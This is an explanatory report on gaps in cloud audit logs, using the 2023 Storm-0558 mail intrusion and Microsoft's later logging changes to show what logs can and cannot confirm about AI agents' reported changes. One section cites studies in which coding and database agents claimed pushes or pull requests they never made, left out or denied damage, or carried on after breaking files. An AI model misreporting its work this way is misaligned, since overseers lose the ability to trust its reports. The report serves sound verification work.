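# Coverage gaps in cloud audit logs and what they mean for agent change records

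## What a cloud audit log records and when a change record is complete

A cloud audit log is a service's own record of the actions taken on its resources. It helps answer "who did what, where, and when", according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. Companies that rent storage, databases or mail from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft do not run the machines themselves, so they depend on the provider's log to find out what happened inside their account. But the log has coverage gaps, which are classes of actions or periods of time for which it has no entries even though actions took place.

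Such gaps matter to anyone who investigates a break-in and to companies that let AI agents work in their cloud accounts. An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, for example to delete files, edit database rows or send mail. When it finishes a task, it reports what it changed, and a reader who wants to check that report will look for matching entries in the provider's log.

### From a request to a log entry

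Suppose a small firm asks an agent to archive last year's invoices. The agent creates a storage bucket (a named container for files), copies 40 invoices into it and deletes the originals.

The caller is the program that runs the agent. It holds a credential, a key or token that ties it to an identity in the firm's account, which can be an employee or a service account set up for software. To delete a file, the program sends an API call, a structured request that names the operation (delete), the resource (one file in one bucket) and any further arguments. The service checks the credential and whether that identity may delete files there, then refuses or removes the file. It can also write an entry about the request to the audit log.

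The documentation of Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, breaks that last step into parts. The component that receives requests generates an audit event at each stage of a request, such as when the request arrives and when the response is complete. A policy then determines which events to record, and a backend, such as a log file, stores them. The policy affects only the log entry and not the request itself, so a request can delete a file without being logged.

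If the service does write an entry for the deletion, its main fields might look like this:

| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Delete file |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:02:11 UTC |
| Place | Bucket "invoices-2025", file "invoice-0417.pdf" |
| Source | The network address that sent the request |
| Outcome | Success |
| Identity | Service account "archive-agent" |

The selection follows a security control from NIST, the US standards institute. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, which sets out the control, requires an audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or objects associated with it.

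The identity field records whose credential was used, not who used it. If the firm had let the agent work under the bookkeeper's account, the entry would list the bookkeeper, and none of the six fields would distinguish her deletions from the agent's.

A log entry can also be present but contain too little information. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calls a database, where the log shows the call but neither the query nor the data returned. The paper measures the two failures separately, as the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary fields that are kept in the entries. A log can score perfectly on the first measure and close to zero on the second. In a list of changes, an entry reading "row updated, success" confirms that an update happened but doesn't show whether the agent wrote the price it claims to have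 written.

### Management events and data events

AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* distinguishes management events, which are operations on a resource or its settings, from data events, which are operations on the content. Creating the archive bucket is a management event, while deleting one invoice inside a bucket is a data event. The document also calls these control-plane and data-plane operations and notes that data events are often high-volume.

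The invoice job produces one management event and at least 80 data events, 40 for the copies and 40 for the deletions, and more if the service also logs the read that each copy requires. A log of management events alone would show that a bucket was created on 5 October, but not what happened to the invoices. This is a problem for anyone checking an agent that edits documents, rows or messages, because nearly all of that agent's work produces data events.

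### Four ways for an entry to be missing

The simplest cause of a missing entry is that nobody turned recording on. In Kubernetes the default audit level is "None", according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, so a request that matches no rule leaves no entry. Rules are checked in order, and the first one that matches a request sets its audit level. An administrator who places a broad "do not record" rule above a narrow "record this" rule therefore disables the narrow one, perhaps without noticing.

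Sometimes events are missing from a log because the customer has not paid for them. Providers charge extra, through a premium licence or add-on, to record certain events or store them for longer. The Storm-0558 intrusion of 2023 was discovered through one of these paid logs.

The service may also have deleted an entry at the end of its retention period, before anyone looked for it. A firm that discovers a missing contract in spring may find that the log goes back only to winter.

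The remaining cause is loss, where the service generated or even stored the event but the reader does not get it. KubeDojo's *Module 6.1*, a training course on Kubernetes logging, teaches operators to look for events that the system dropped because the storage backend was under pressure. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a teaching case in which a server's log for one particular hour disappeared during a storage migration. A search can also fail to return an entry that is still in storage. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a proposal for receipts that the receiving service signs, describes a log operator who hands over ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten pass every cryptographic check.

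These four gaps look identical in the log because the entries are simply absent. An outsider can work out which entries could not be there from the settings in force on a given day, the customer's licence and the published retention period, but no document shows which entries were lost. Numbering can help reveal lost entries. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, numbers the entries on each channel consecutively, so an omission leaves a visible gap in the sequence. This works only on channels that pass through the recorder.

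In every case, an event missing from the log may still have happened. Zhao applies this to the lost hour, whose log should have contained a person's approval of an email. An auditor who reported the email as unapproved would be making an error, because the person may have approved it. The auditor has to leave the finding on approval undecided and report the lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping.

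### What an agent change record is

An agent change record is the list of changes that an AI agent, or the software running it, reports after a task. For the invoice job it would have 81 lines, for one new bucket, 40 copies and 40 deletions. The model may write the record as a prose summary in its last message, or the harness (the software that carries out the model's tool calls) may compile a list from the calls it handled.

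*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the closing messages of coding agents with the harness's log of tool calls in 5,115 real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. That figure counts every call, including reads and searches that changed nothing, so it does not mean that about 90% of changes go unreported, and a summary is expected to be shorter than a log. The individual cases where a report included a change that was missing from the log are more worrying for a checker. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but its log ended with a status check and contained no push. Another reported a new pull request by number, but its log contained only calls that inspected an existing test run.

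Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open-weight models database tasks with hidden hazards and compared each report with the measured state of the data. Of the trials in which an agent did damage, at least 20% ended without a usable account of it, usually because the agent had used up its 15 turns before writing a report. Of the reports that were written in these trials, at least 4% missed or denied the change. The models had mostly 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the team added the analysis behind these counts afterwards, so the rates should not be assumed to apply to the largest current systems. The cause of most of the missing accounts is less tied to model size, because a run that stops halfway leaves its changes in place without a list of them.

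*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers similar evidence from reports of real damage to files. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People reported these cases because something broke, so they don't provide a base rate for ordinary work.

A list that the harness compiles avoids the model's selective prose, but it still comes from a single source. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. They also ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, unmodified. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, its saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. The harness had refused those calls, for example because the model sent several in one reply, and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal.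 No change to the outside world was missing from the records in these runs, but the records looked complete, and the team found the gaps only because it kept a second log outside the harness.

This is why the provider's log is of interest. The storage service that deletes the invoice is a separate program from the agent, a different company runs it, and what it records does not depend on what the agent later reports. Its log is close to an independent record, meaning a record of the same actions by a party that neither the agent nor its operator can cause to omit or alter entries. It is not fully independent because the operator is usually the provider's customer, and the customer often chooses which events the service records, so an operator who cannot change any entry may still be able to stop the service from recording a whole class of events.

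Even a perfect log from the provider could not confirm everything an agent reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin's start-up against a mock client, got a result in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The agent had run the test, but its conclusion was wrong, and the plugin hung the next time the user tried to start it. An audit log can help check a claim such as "I deleted these 40 files", but to check "the archive is now in order", someone has to look at the archive.

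### Completeness, integrity and occurrence

People who offer a log as proof tend to run three properties together. Completeness means that every action in scope has an entry. Integrity means that nobody has altered or removed the existing entries since they were written. Occurrence means that a recorded event really happened. Zhao takes the distinction between occurrence and completeness from ISA 315, an international standard for financial auditors, and illustrates how completeness comes apart from integrity with an invented firm whose agent sends email:

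- The agent's log, which carries a signature, lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses.
- The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass, shows four from the agent's account.
- The signature on the agent's log is valid.

The valid signature is evidence of integrity, and the gateway's matching lines are evidence of occurrence for the three emails on the list. Neither accounts for the fourth email, which is missing from the list and so raises a question of completeness. The agent may have sent it by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Until another field settles who sent the email, Zhao can only suspect that the agent's list is incomplete.

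Stronger tamper protection does not close the gap. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained (each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain) and signed. Each step up makes tampering easier to detect, but none adds an entry that was never written. Dai and colleagues tested this on a real harness, the coding tool aider, by adding a hash chain to its record and making it falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28. An intact chain therefore does not guarantee that a record is complete or that the events in it happened, because a harness can hash or sign a false record as easily as a true one.

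A checker tests for occurrence by looking for each line of the agent's list in the other record, which catches invented changes. Testing for completeness means starting from the other record and checking that the agent listed every change in it. Reconciliation does both, entry by entry, but it can reveal an omitted change only if the other record contains it. In the email example, all outgoing mail passes through the gateway, so a fifth email would have appeared in the gateway's record.

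A cloud audit log often offers less than that gateway. In the invoice job, the agent reports 81 changes, but a provider's log that records only management events has an entry for just one of them, the creation of the new bucket. The missing entries are not evidence against the other 80 changes, because the log would not record them even if they happened. If the agent also deleted a signed contract from the old bucket and left the deletion off its list, the log would be the same. Zhao proves a general form of this result and sets out the conditions under which a claim of completeness can hold. For every provider, we therefore need to ask what anyone can say about the agent's list if the log has a gap.

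## Storm-0558: an intrusion found through a paid log

In May and June 2023, hackers read mail belonging to 22 organisations that used Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service. Opening a message is a data event, and most victims had no log that recorded it. The US State Department had one because it paid for a more expensive licence, and it was the first to notice the intrusion. Victims without that log found it very hard to learn what had happened in their mailboxes.

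The fullest account of the case is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector security experts, gathered evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, the State and Commerce Departments and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The Board describes Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for the intruders, as an espionage group with ties to China.

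### How one key opened the mailboxes

When someone signs in to web mail, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user and carries a cryptographic signature. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who holds the signing key can make such tokens without knowing the user's password.

Storm-0558 held a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether after a major outage linked to its manual replacement process. The company had no system to alert staff to old keys, and the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

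A consumer key should not have given Storm-0558 access to government mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the error to a software library that checked whether a signature was genuine but not whether the key was the right kind for the account. Developers who updated the mail systems in 2022 assumed the library checked both. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that, with the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could enter essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

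The group used this access selectively. It entered mailboxes at the 22 organisations, as well as 503 related personal accounts. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

### State's "Big Yellow Taxi" rule

The State Department caught the group with an alert rule that its security team had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule analysed one type of Microsoft 365 audit event, MailItemsAccessed, which records access to messages in a mailbox. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), a public warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, explains that Exchange Online generates this event when a licensed user accesses mailbox items through any program or protocol. The entries include an ID for the application involved.

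That ID mattered because the identity field was little help. The forged tokens let Storm-0558 pose as valid users, so the log entry for a stolen message could name a real employee. But State's team had three years of experience with odd mailbox access. It had used the log entries to list every application that opened mail in the department and had set alerts for departures from this baseline.

Suppose the past few months of log entries show two applications opening an official's mail, one on her laptop and one on her phone. If a third application then opens her messages, a rule of this kind raises an alert, even though the entry carries her name and the token passed every check. Another rule at State checked how applications interacted with Exchange Online against their usual behaviour.

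State noticed anomalies on 15 June, and the next day an analyst saw several Big Yellow Taxi alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. State's team rated the event as moderate, contacted Microsoft that same Friday, and kept investigating over the holiday weekend. The team soon found that the accounts belonged to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing, and it had confirmed the intrusion by 19 June.

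The rule depended on State's G5 licence, a government plan that included Purview Audit (Premium). Customers without this premium tier could not get the MailItemsAccessed log, and CISA and the FBI knew of no other audit log that would have detected the activity. Microsoft had not noticed the activity. Its *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity* (2023) states that the company began investigating on 16 June, based on information from a customer.

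CISA later examined whether the group could have read the mail without leaving these entries. CISA did not have the stolen key, so it generated ordinary tokens in web mail and used the same API through which Storm-0558 had taken the messages. Analysis of the group's tools confirmed that the test differed from the real activity only in not using a forged token. CISA concluded that the group could not have avoided generating MailItemsAccessed entries. This is good evidence that the log covered this way of reading mail, although it doesn't show that every read produced an entry.

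Even with the log, State's list of affected accounts grew in stages. It had six accounts by 19 June, and the Cyber Safety Review Board adds another six for 21 to 24 June. State later found a thirteenth through a copy of the disk from a server that Storm-0558 had used, which the US government had obtained from the hosting company by legal process. This second record exposed the omission, much as the mail gateway did in the example of the four emails. The Board does not explain why State's own logs had not already led to the thirteenth account, but it does mention that the logs customers received did not show how the tokens in this incident were related. That made the intruder's activity harder to follow from one token to the next.

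### Commerce, the UK and other victims without the log

Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the intrusion on 23 June, a week after State's report. Microsoft then enabled G5 logging for the department, but the new entries covered only activity from that point on. It could not supply earlier entries because it had never collected them for a customer without the premium licence, so no later payment or court order could have recovered them.

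Microsoft first gave 21 June as the date when Storm-0558 accessed and took Commerce's data. Audit logs that Microsoft later provided showed access on 6 June, 15 days earlier. The earlier date cannot have come from MailItemsAccessed entries in Commerce's own G5 log, because that log did not exist for early June. Microsoft told Commerce that some of its information came from additional logging available only to Microsoft's internal teams, but the Board does not say which log showed the earlier access.

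The earliest entry in a partial log shows only that access had begun by then. This still applies to 6 June, as it did to 21 June, and Commerce could not check either date against a full record of its own.

Commerce asked Microsoft for the internal logs to judge the damage itself and find out whether the intrusion had reached the department's bureaus. Microsoft shared parts of the affected audit logs, along with network addresses for Commerce to search for. The Board found that this incomplete data limited Commerce's ability to assess the incident. In the meantime, the department collected the affected users' devices and suspended use of their mailboxes, although the intruder had not needed the devices.

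The UK victims had no enhanced logging either, which made it hard for the NCSC to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Microsoft's initial advice led the NCSC to suspect, wrongly, that the group was stealing tokens from devices, particularly iPhones and iPads, and the NCSC spent the first two days gathering as many of them as it could. Microsoft at first reported three affected UK accounts and later identified more victims.

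By the second week the NCSC had turned to working out which data the group had taken. For the most sensitive cases it briefed the victims individually and asked them what might have been in the stolen mail. A victim who can describe what her mailbox held still can't know which messages an intruder opened. The Board reports that Storm-0558 took "an unknown number of emails" from the UK organisations.

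A human rights organisation could not even confirm that an intrusion had occurred. In Dark Reading's *Microsoft 'Logging Tax' Hinders Incident Response, Experts Warn*, Steven Adair of the security firm Volexity describes investigating for the organisation after Microsoft notified it of unauthorised access. His team, which often investigates incidents in Microsoft 365, could find no evidence of that access. The organisation had an E3 licence, a cheaper plan that generally did not include MailItemsAccessed, so its logs lacked the only entries that would have shown the intrusion.

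People with personal accounts also relied on others to tell them about the intrusion, and some did not believe the message. Don Bacon, a US congressman, received an email urging him to change his password. He thought it looked fraudulent and changed the password without using the email's link. He learned of the break-in only when the FBI contacted him a month later. Other victims told the FBI they had mistaken Microsoft's notices for spam.

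### What Microsoft could not find in its own logs

Microsoft could see much more of the intrusion than any customer could, and only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. Once it had revoked the 2016 key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any further use of the key had to come from the intruder. The group kept trying the revoked key, and Microsoft used those attempts to work out how far the group's access had reached. Microsoft also obtained the program the group used to sign its tokens, which helped Microsoft search its logs.

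Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because the date rested on logs with a standard retention period of 30 days. Microsoft received State's report on 16 June, 32 days after 15 May. That is close to the limit of the surviving logs, so investigators would have found a start date around then whether the group began in mid-May or long before. The first server that Microsoft linked to the operation also dates from mid-May, which gives the date some separate support, though earlier servers may have gone unidentified.

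Microsoft's list of victims may have the same limit. If its search relied on logs that went back only about a month, a mailbox that Storm-0558 read only in April would not have shown up. The Board reports no such case, and Microsoft believes it knows exactly how many people the group targeted.

The larger gap is that Microsoft had no logs that could show how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. Nine months after the discovery, it knew neither and told the Board that it was still investigating. Its 46 hypotheses about how the group could have obtained the key ranged from an insider who copied it at its creation to a quantum computer that could break the cryptography.

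For six months the public record suggested otherwise. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that its technical investigation had concluded, and it gave the following explanation:

1. A system that signed consumer tokens crashed in April 2021, and the crash produced a snapshot of the system's memory.
2. The snapshot contained the key by mistake, and Microsoft's checks did not notice it.
3. Staff moved the snapshot to a less protected network in order to study the crash.
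4. Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who had access to the snapshot.

Microsoft said that "due to log retention policies" it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft, but it called this route the most probable one. In March 2024 it corrected the post to say that it had not found any snapshot containing the key. It had told the Board in November 2023 that it knew the post was inaccurate. Microsoft still hypothesized, more broadly, that the key left the secure environment through an operational error and that the group reached the key through the engineer's account.

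The Board objected to the delay because customers had relied on the post to judge their own risk. Nobody could rule out that the vulnerability was still open or that the group had taken other keys, but a reader in the autumn of 2023 would have concluded that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause. Microsoft could not use the log to confirm or rule out the snapshot explanation, which was plausible, but published it with more confidence than its evidence allowed.

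It is also unclear whether Microsoft deleted the relevant log entries or never recorded them. Microsoft's remark about retention suggests that it deleted them on schedule, but the Board records only that Microsoft did not have the logs. If access to the snapshot was never logged, a longer retention period would not have helped. *Storm-0558 Update*, from Wiz, a cloud security company that also gave evidence to the Board, accepts Microsoft's explanation without question. It calls the lack of logs understandable for activity that may have stretched over two years, and concludes that Microsoft can account for only part of what the group did.

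In Recommendation 5, the Board responds to this gap by asking every cloud provider to log all access to its identity systems and the private keys inside them, analyse these logs continuously, and keep enough evidence to detect key theft. The provider should keep the logs while a key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires. The Board suggests keeping some especially valuable logs for ten years or more.

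Microsoft invalidated the 2016 key on 24 June 2023. Under the recommendation, it would have logged access to the key from 2016 and kept that log until at least June 2025. Investigators in the summer of 2023 would have had about seven years of entries to search instead of none.

Whether such logs would have revealed the theft depends on where it happened. A log of access to the signing system covers only the place where the key is supposed to be. If a copy did leave inside a snapshot that nobody believed contained a key, the theft took place on another network. The recommendation covers that case only if the provider also has good records for the places where a copy could end up, so its wording about detecting key theft matters as much as its wording about access.

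Microsoft also lacked a record of issued credentials that could have exposed the forgery while it was happening. The Board describes how Google gives as many of its credentials as possible a unique identifier and enters each one in a database when it issues it. Google can then reconcile credentials against the database at the moment of access and detect any that it did not issue. Microsoft's system had no such check and accepted tokens that it had never issued.

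### The licence or the analysis

State had both the premium log and a team that knew how to use it, and people who have commented on the case disagree about which mattered more. At a July 2023 briefing reported by Federal News Network, a senior CISA official told journalists that finding the intrusion depended on the log, and confirmed that organisations without the premium tier could not have identified the activity by themselves. The official added that most organisations that use Microsoft 365 or similar platforms do not pay for such logging.

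The Cyber Safety Review Board judged that buying the log would not have been enough on its own, and gave more weight to the analysis. It heard that few organisations studied the very large MailItemsAccessed log in detail, which smaller ones would find difficult. The Board still wanted providers to stop charging extra for security logs, and Microsoft has since moved more of them out of the premium tier.

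In Dark Reading, security expert Jake Williams argued that premium logs alone would not have detected Storm-0558's activity with specificity. Adair replied, in effect, that an agency had uncovered the operation through anomalous MailItemsAccessed entries. The two claims are compatible, since the log could have been necessary for detection, as Adair implies, without being sufficient, as Williams argues. Williams also objected to the extra charge for the logs, which he called a "logging tax".

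The case doesn't show how often organisations with the log would have left it unread. According to the Board, few if any of the other victims had the G5 licence, so there is no documented victim that had the entries and overlooked them. We can only compare one organisation that had both the log and a skilled team with many others that didn't have the log. State's skill with this log also doesn't guarantee that it could detect an intrusion in its other systems. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that until State implements one of GAO's recommendations, it may lack the complete log information it needs to detect and investigate attacks.

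The answer also depends on how an organisation uses the log. Investigating a warning takes far less than discovering an unknown intruder, which requires a baseline, a detection rule and people to follow up alerts that are usually false. Adair's team knew that the mailboxes had been a target and had experience with this kind of search. A few entries with an unfamiliar application ID might have been enough for them to confirm the notice and begin listing the messages involved.

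For this second use, the log matters more than the analysis because events must be logged as they happen but can be analysed later. An organisation that kept logs without reviewing them can hire Volexity in July to study entries from May, but if it lacked the licence in May, it has no entries to study. Commerce had a security team, help from CISA and eventually the G5 log, but it still could not see what had happened before it had that log.

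Someone checking an AI agent's change record is usually in this easier position, because they know when the task ran and which credential the agent used. A simple search may be enough to compare the log with the agent's list, but only if someone enabled the right log before the task began.

The price explains why many organisations had not done so. Dark Reading reports that the E3 plan costs $23 per user per month and the E5 plan $38. For an organisation with 100 staff, the difference is $18,000 a year, and the benefit is hard to see before an incident. Williams adds that some organisations buy the higher licence only for certain accounts. Their log then covers only some mailboxes, and an investigator who does not know which accounts had the licence may mistake missing entries for a lack of activity.

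### What each victim could establish about its mailboxes

| Victim | Its own log of mail access | Could establish | Could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | In place before the discovery | That an unexpected application had opened mail, and whose | That its list of accounts was complete |
| Commerce Department | Only from the day Microsoft enabled it | Activity after that day | When access began, or what the group read before |
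| UK organisations | No enhanced log | What the mailboxes had contained | Whether Microsoft's account of earlier activity was right |
| Human rights organisation | None under its E3 licence | That it had received a warning | Whether anyone had read its mail |

State was in the best position of the four, but its log was better evidence that some accounts had been accessed than that no others had been. To claim that no other account was affected, State needed entries for every mailbox over the whole period, and it needed to recognise every application the group had used. If State had made that claim when it had found only twelve accounts, it would have been wrong, because there was a thirteenth.

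The remaining victims had to rely on Microsoft to learn that they had been breached and how extensively. Microsoft was a separate party with better records, but its own key and software had made the intrusion possible, and customers had no records of their own to check its account against. The seized server was valuable because its contents did not depend on what Microsoft had chosen to log or share.

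An organisation with an E3 licence that Microsoft never contacted could not have ruled out a Storm-0558 intrusion by searching its logs in July 2023. It would have found no sign of one, but Adair's team also found none in the logs of an organisation that Microsoft had named as a victim.

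## Microsoft's audit logs since 2023

After Storm-0558, Microsoft added MailItemsAccessed, the event the State Department had used to detect the intruders, to its cheaper plans. An organisation with an E3 licence should now have the log entries that the human rights organisation lacked in 2023. But an administrator's old settings can still exclude these entries for particular mailboxes, and some mailbox changes are logged only if someone has turned on logging for them. In September 2024, a bug also destroyed some of Microsoft's security logs over several weeks, including sign-in records.

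### A promise in July 2023 and a slow delivery

On 19 July 2023, a week after CISA and the FBI published their warning about the intrusion, Microsoft announced changes to Purview Audit (Standard), the logging service in its cheaper plans. In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, the company promised that the service would record detailed mail access and more than 30 other types of event previously limited to Purview Audit (Premium). It would also keep entries for 180 days instead of 90, and neither change would cost customers more. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in the announcement that her agency had worked on this with Microsoft for over a year. That work therefore began before the intrusion, though the timing suggests that the intrusion sped it up.

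In October Microsoft listed 30 new events. Half concern Teams, its chat and meeting service, and only three concern mail: MailItemsAccessed, Send, and a record of what a user typed into the search bar.

Microsoft extended the retention period first, from 90 to 180 days, but only for entries generated from 17 October 2023 onwards. The new events took longer. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quotes Nathan McNulty, a security architect, who pointed out that the three mail events would not arrive until September 2024. In the meantime, the log still didn't show customers who had opened which message.

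Federal agencies were the first to get the new log events. After a six-month pilot with some of them, CISA announced in February 2024 that every civilian agency using Purview would get the events, whatever its licence. Casey Kahsen (2024) told Microsoft's government customers in *CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook* that the company was switching them over in stages so that it could monitor the load on its systems.

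The dates for everyone else are less clear. In January 2024 Microsoft told customers to expect a preview from March to June and the standard release from late June to mid-September. According to CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), all commercial customers had access by May 2024 and the roll-out ended in June. CISA may have counted the preview. Either way, the last commercial customers waited 10 to 14 months after the announcement. An organisation could have found its own date from its first MailItemsAccessed entry, but with 180-day retention that entry was gone by the spring of 2025 unless someone had saved a copy.

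The playbook began as a guide for federal agencies in February 2024, and CISA published a revised version for everyone in January 2025. It explains what each new event records and how investigators can use it. It also gives commands for checking that a mailbox produces the events, which is worth doing even for customers with the right licence.

### The Board's Recommendations 4 and 10

The Cyber Safety Review Board published its report in spring 2024, when federal agencies were already receiving the new events. In Recommendation 4, the Board asked cloud providers to treat security logging as a core part of their services and to give customers the basic means to detect, prevent or measure an intrusion. It accepted that many customers would still need extra tools for analysis, from the provider or another company.

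Under Recommendation 10, a task force led by CISA, with the providers as members, should define a minimum standard for default logging, and the providers should adopt it. The standard would require a log entry for every access to a customer's business data, including access by the provider. Customers could see these entries without paying extra, and the provider would keep them for at least six months.

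Microsoft's cheaper plans keep logs for 180 days, which roughly matches the six months in the proposal. They fall short of it on coverage, because by default they still don't record some access and many changes. Microsoft's change also grew out of its talks with the government and does not bind other providers. A common standard would have covered Amazon and Google too.

It is unclear whether CISA ever formed the task force. Its January 2025 playbook, which summarized the federal response nine months after the Board's report, described work with Microsoft but no standard for the industry. That same month, the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. This left the Board with no members in the middle of an investigation into intrusions at US telephone companies, and no one to follow up its earlier recommendations.

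### Who should pay for the logs

CISA holds that technology providers should supply "high-quality audit logs to customers at no extra charge or additional configuration". CISA executive Eric Goldstein argued for this on the ground that every organisation has a right to safe and secure technology. Charging for logs also leaves customers who can't afford them with no alternative, because only the provider can record what happens inside its mail service.

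The first argument for charging for logs is the volume of data. Many organisations copy their logs into a monitoring system that collects entries from many sources and raises alerts, and they often pay for it by the amount of data. Kahsen warned that the new events could increase the data flowing into a customer's system by up to ten times, and advised customers to plan for this to avoid unexpected expenses. Federal agencies asked whether the government would cover the increase, and CISA answered that neither it nor the White House budget office would. Microsoft added that customers differ in where they want to store logs, how they analyse them and how long they need them. On this view, a single free package would give some customers too little and make others pay, through the price of the basic plan, for storage they do not use.

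The tenfold increase affects an organisation that copies its log elsewhere, while one that leaves the entries with Microsoft gets 180 days of storage for no added fee. This difference weakens the case for charging for the recording itself. Microsoft's decision to extend recording to E3 customers also suggests that it could bear the cost, even if it had to add those customers gradually.

Charging extra for longer storage and analysis is easier to defend, but it still creates a problem for organisations that must keep logs for a long time. Redmondmag notes that CISA recommends a year of log storage to government agencies, about twice what the cheaper Standard plan provides. To follow that recommendation, an agency on Standard must either copy its log to another system or buy Premium before the entries expire.

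Copying logs to another system can lose data. Agencies that fed their logs into Splunk, a widely used monitoring system, told CISA that one connector left out events for opened mail, so staff had to look those up by hand in Microsoft's portal. Others received entries that were missing fields present in the original. Anyone who relies on a copy for evidence should compare a sample of it with Microsoft's own log while both still exist.

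Microsoft still charges separately for some auditing. An organisation must turn on pay-as-you-go billing before Microsoft will audit the use of certain AI applications outside Microsoft 365.

### What a Premium licence still adds

Microsoft's comparison of the two services now shows more difference in how long it keeps entries than in which events it records:

| | Standard | Premium |
|---|---|---|
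| Record of opened mail | Yes, with E3 or above | Yes, plus the message's sensitivity label |
| Storage of mail, file and sign-in entries | 180 days | One year |
| Storage of other entries | 180 days | 180 days, longer if the customer sets a policy |
| Ten-year storage | No | With a further licence for each user |
| Application details on Teams messages | No | Yes |
| Speed of automated downloads | Basic | About twice as fast |

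The application details matter more for agents than their place in the table suggests. State recognised the intruders by the ID of the application that opened the mail. Standard logs include that ID for mail, but only Premium logs include the application context field for Teams messages. If an agent posts to Teams under an employee's account, someone checking a Standard log may therefore be unable to tell the agent's message from one the employee typed.

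Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about whether Standard or Premium includes records of opened mail. The comparison still describes visibility of opened mail as a benefit of Premium, while the guide for investigators places MailItemsAccessed in Standard. A commentary on the playbook at Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, says that readers must enable the Premium feature for a user whose activity they want to audit. The investigators' guide is more likely to be right, since it matches both the January 2024 notice to customers and the playbook.

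An administrator has to assign the Premium licence to each user and check that the Advanced Auditing setting is on for that person. Microsoft then starts logging the extra details within 24 hours. In an organisation with mixed licences, this now affects how far back the log goes as well as what it contains. Suppose a finance director has Premium and her assistant has Standard. A search for events from eight months ago can return the director's deletions but none of the assistant's, which can make it look as though only the director deleted anything.

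When Microsoft adds an entry to the log, it fixes how long the entry will be kept. Upgrading the assistant's licence or adding a new retention policy later has no effect on existing entries.

According to CISA, Microsoft 365 Business plans and trial accounts included access to the audit log in January 2025, but recording was off by default, although Microsoft intended to change this. According to Microsoft's 2026 documentation, recording is on by default for "most" organisations. The documentation lists only the E3 and E5 plans for MailItemsAccessed. A small firm on a Business plan shouldn't assume its log contains anything until it has searched it.

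### Mailbox changes that leave no entry

Suppose an employee with an E3 licence asks an agent to tidy her mailbox. The agent signs in as her, moves 200 messages into project folders, deletes 30, sends 5 replies and adds 2 meetings to her calendar. Under Microsoft's default settings, the log records the deletions and replies but not the moves or meetings, so 202 of the 237 changes are missing from it.

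The defaults depend partly on how the agent signs in. A delegate is an account that has permission to use someone else's mailbox.

| What the agent does | Signed in as the owner | Signed in as a delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a message | Logged | Logged |
| Sends a message | Logged | Logged |
| Deletes a message | Logged | Logged |
| Moves a message to another folder | Not by default | Not by default |
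| Creates a calendar entry | Not by default | Logged |
| Searches the mailbox | Only in Outlook or Mail, and only if enabled | Not available |

An administrator can add moves and calendar entries to the list of recorded actions. Each mailbox has three such lists, one each for owners, delegates and administrators. Microsoft adds new default events to each list as it releases them, but it stops updating a list once someone edits it, even to add a single event. The log still records the events already on that list, but an administrator has to add any new ones by hand.

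An organisation with the right licence can still lack MailItemsAccessed. If an administrator customised the lists of audited actions for some mailboxes before the roll-out, those mailboxes did not pick up the new event in 2024. Microsoft explained this in its January 2024 notice and asked administrators to act by 4 November, but the notice expired on 4 March, before the standard release had begun. An administrator who took over the job that summer would no longer have seen it in Microsoft's message centre.

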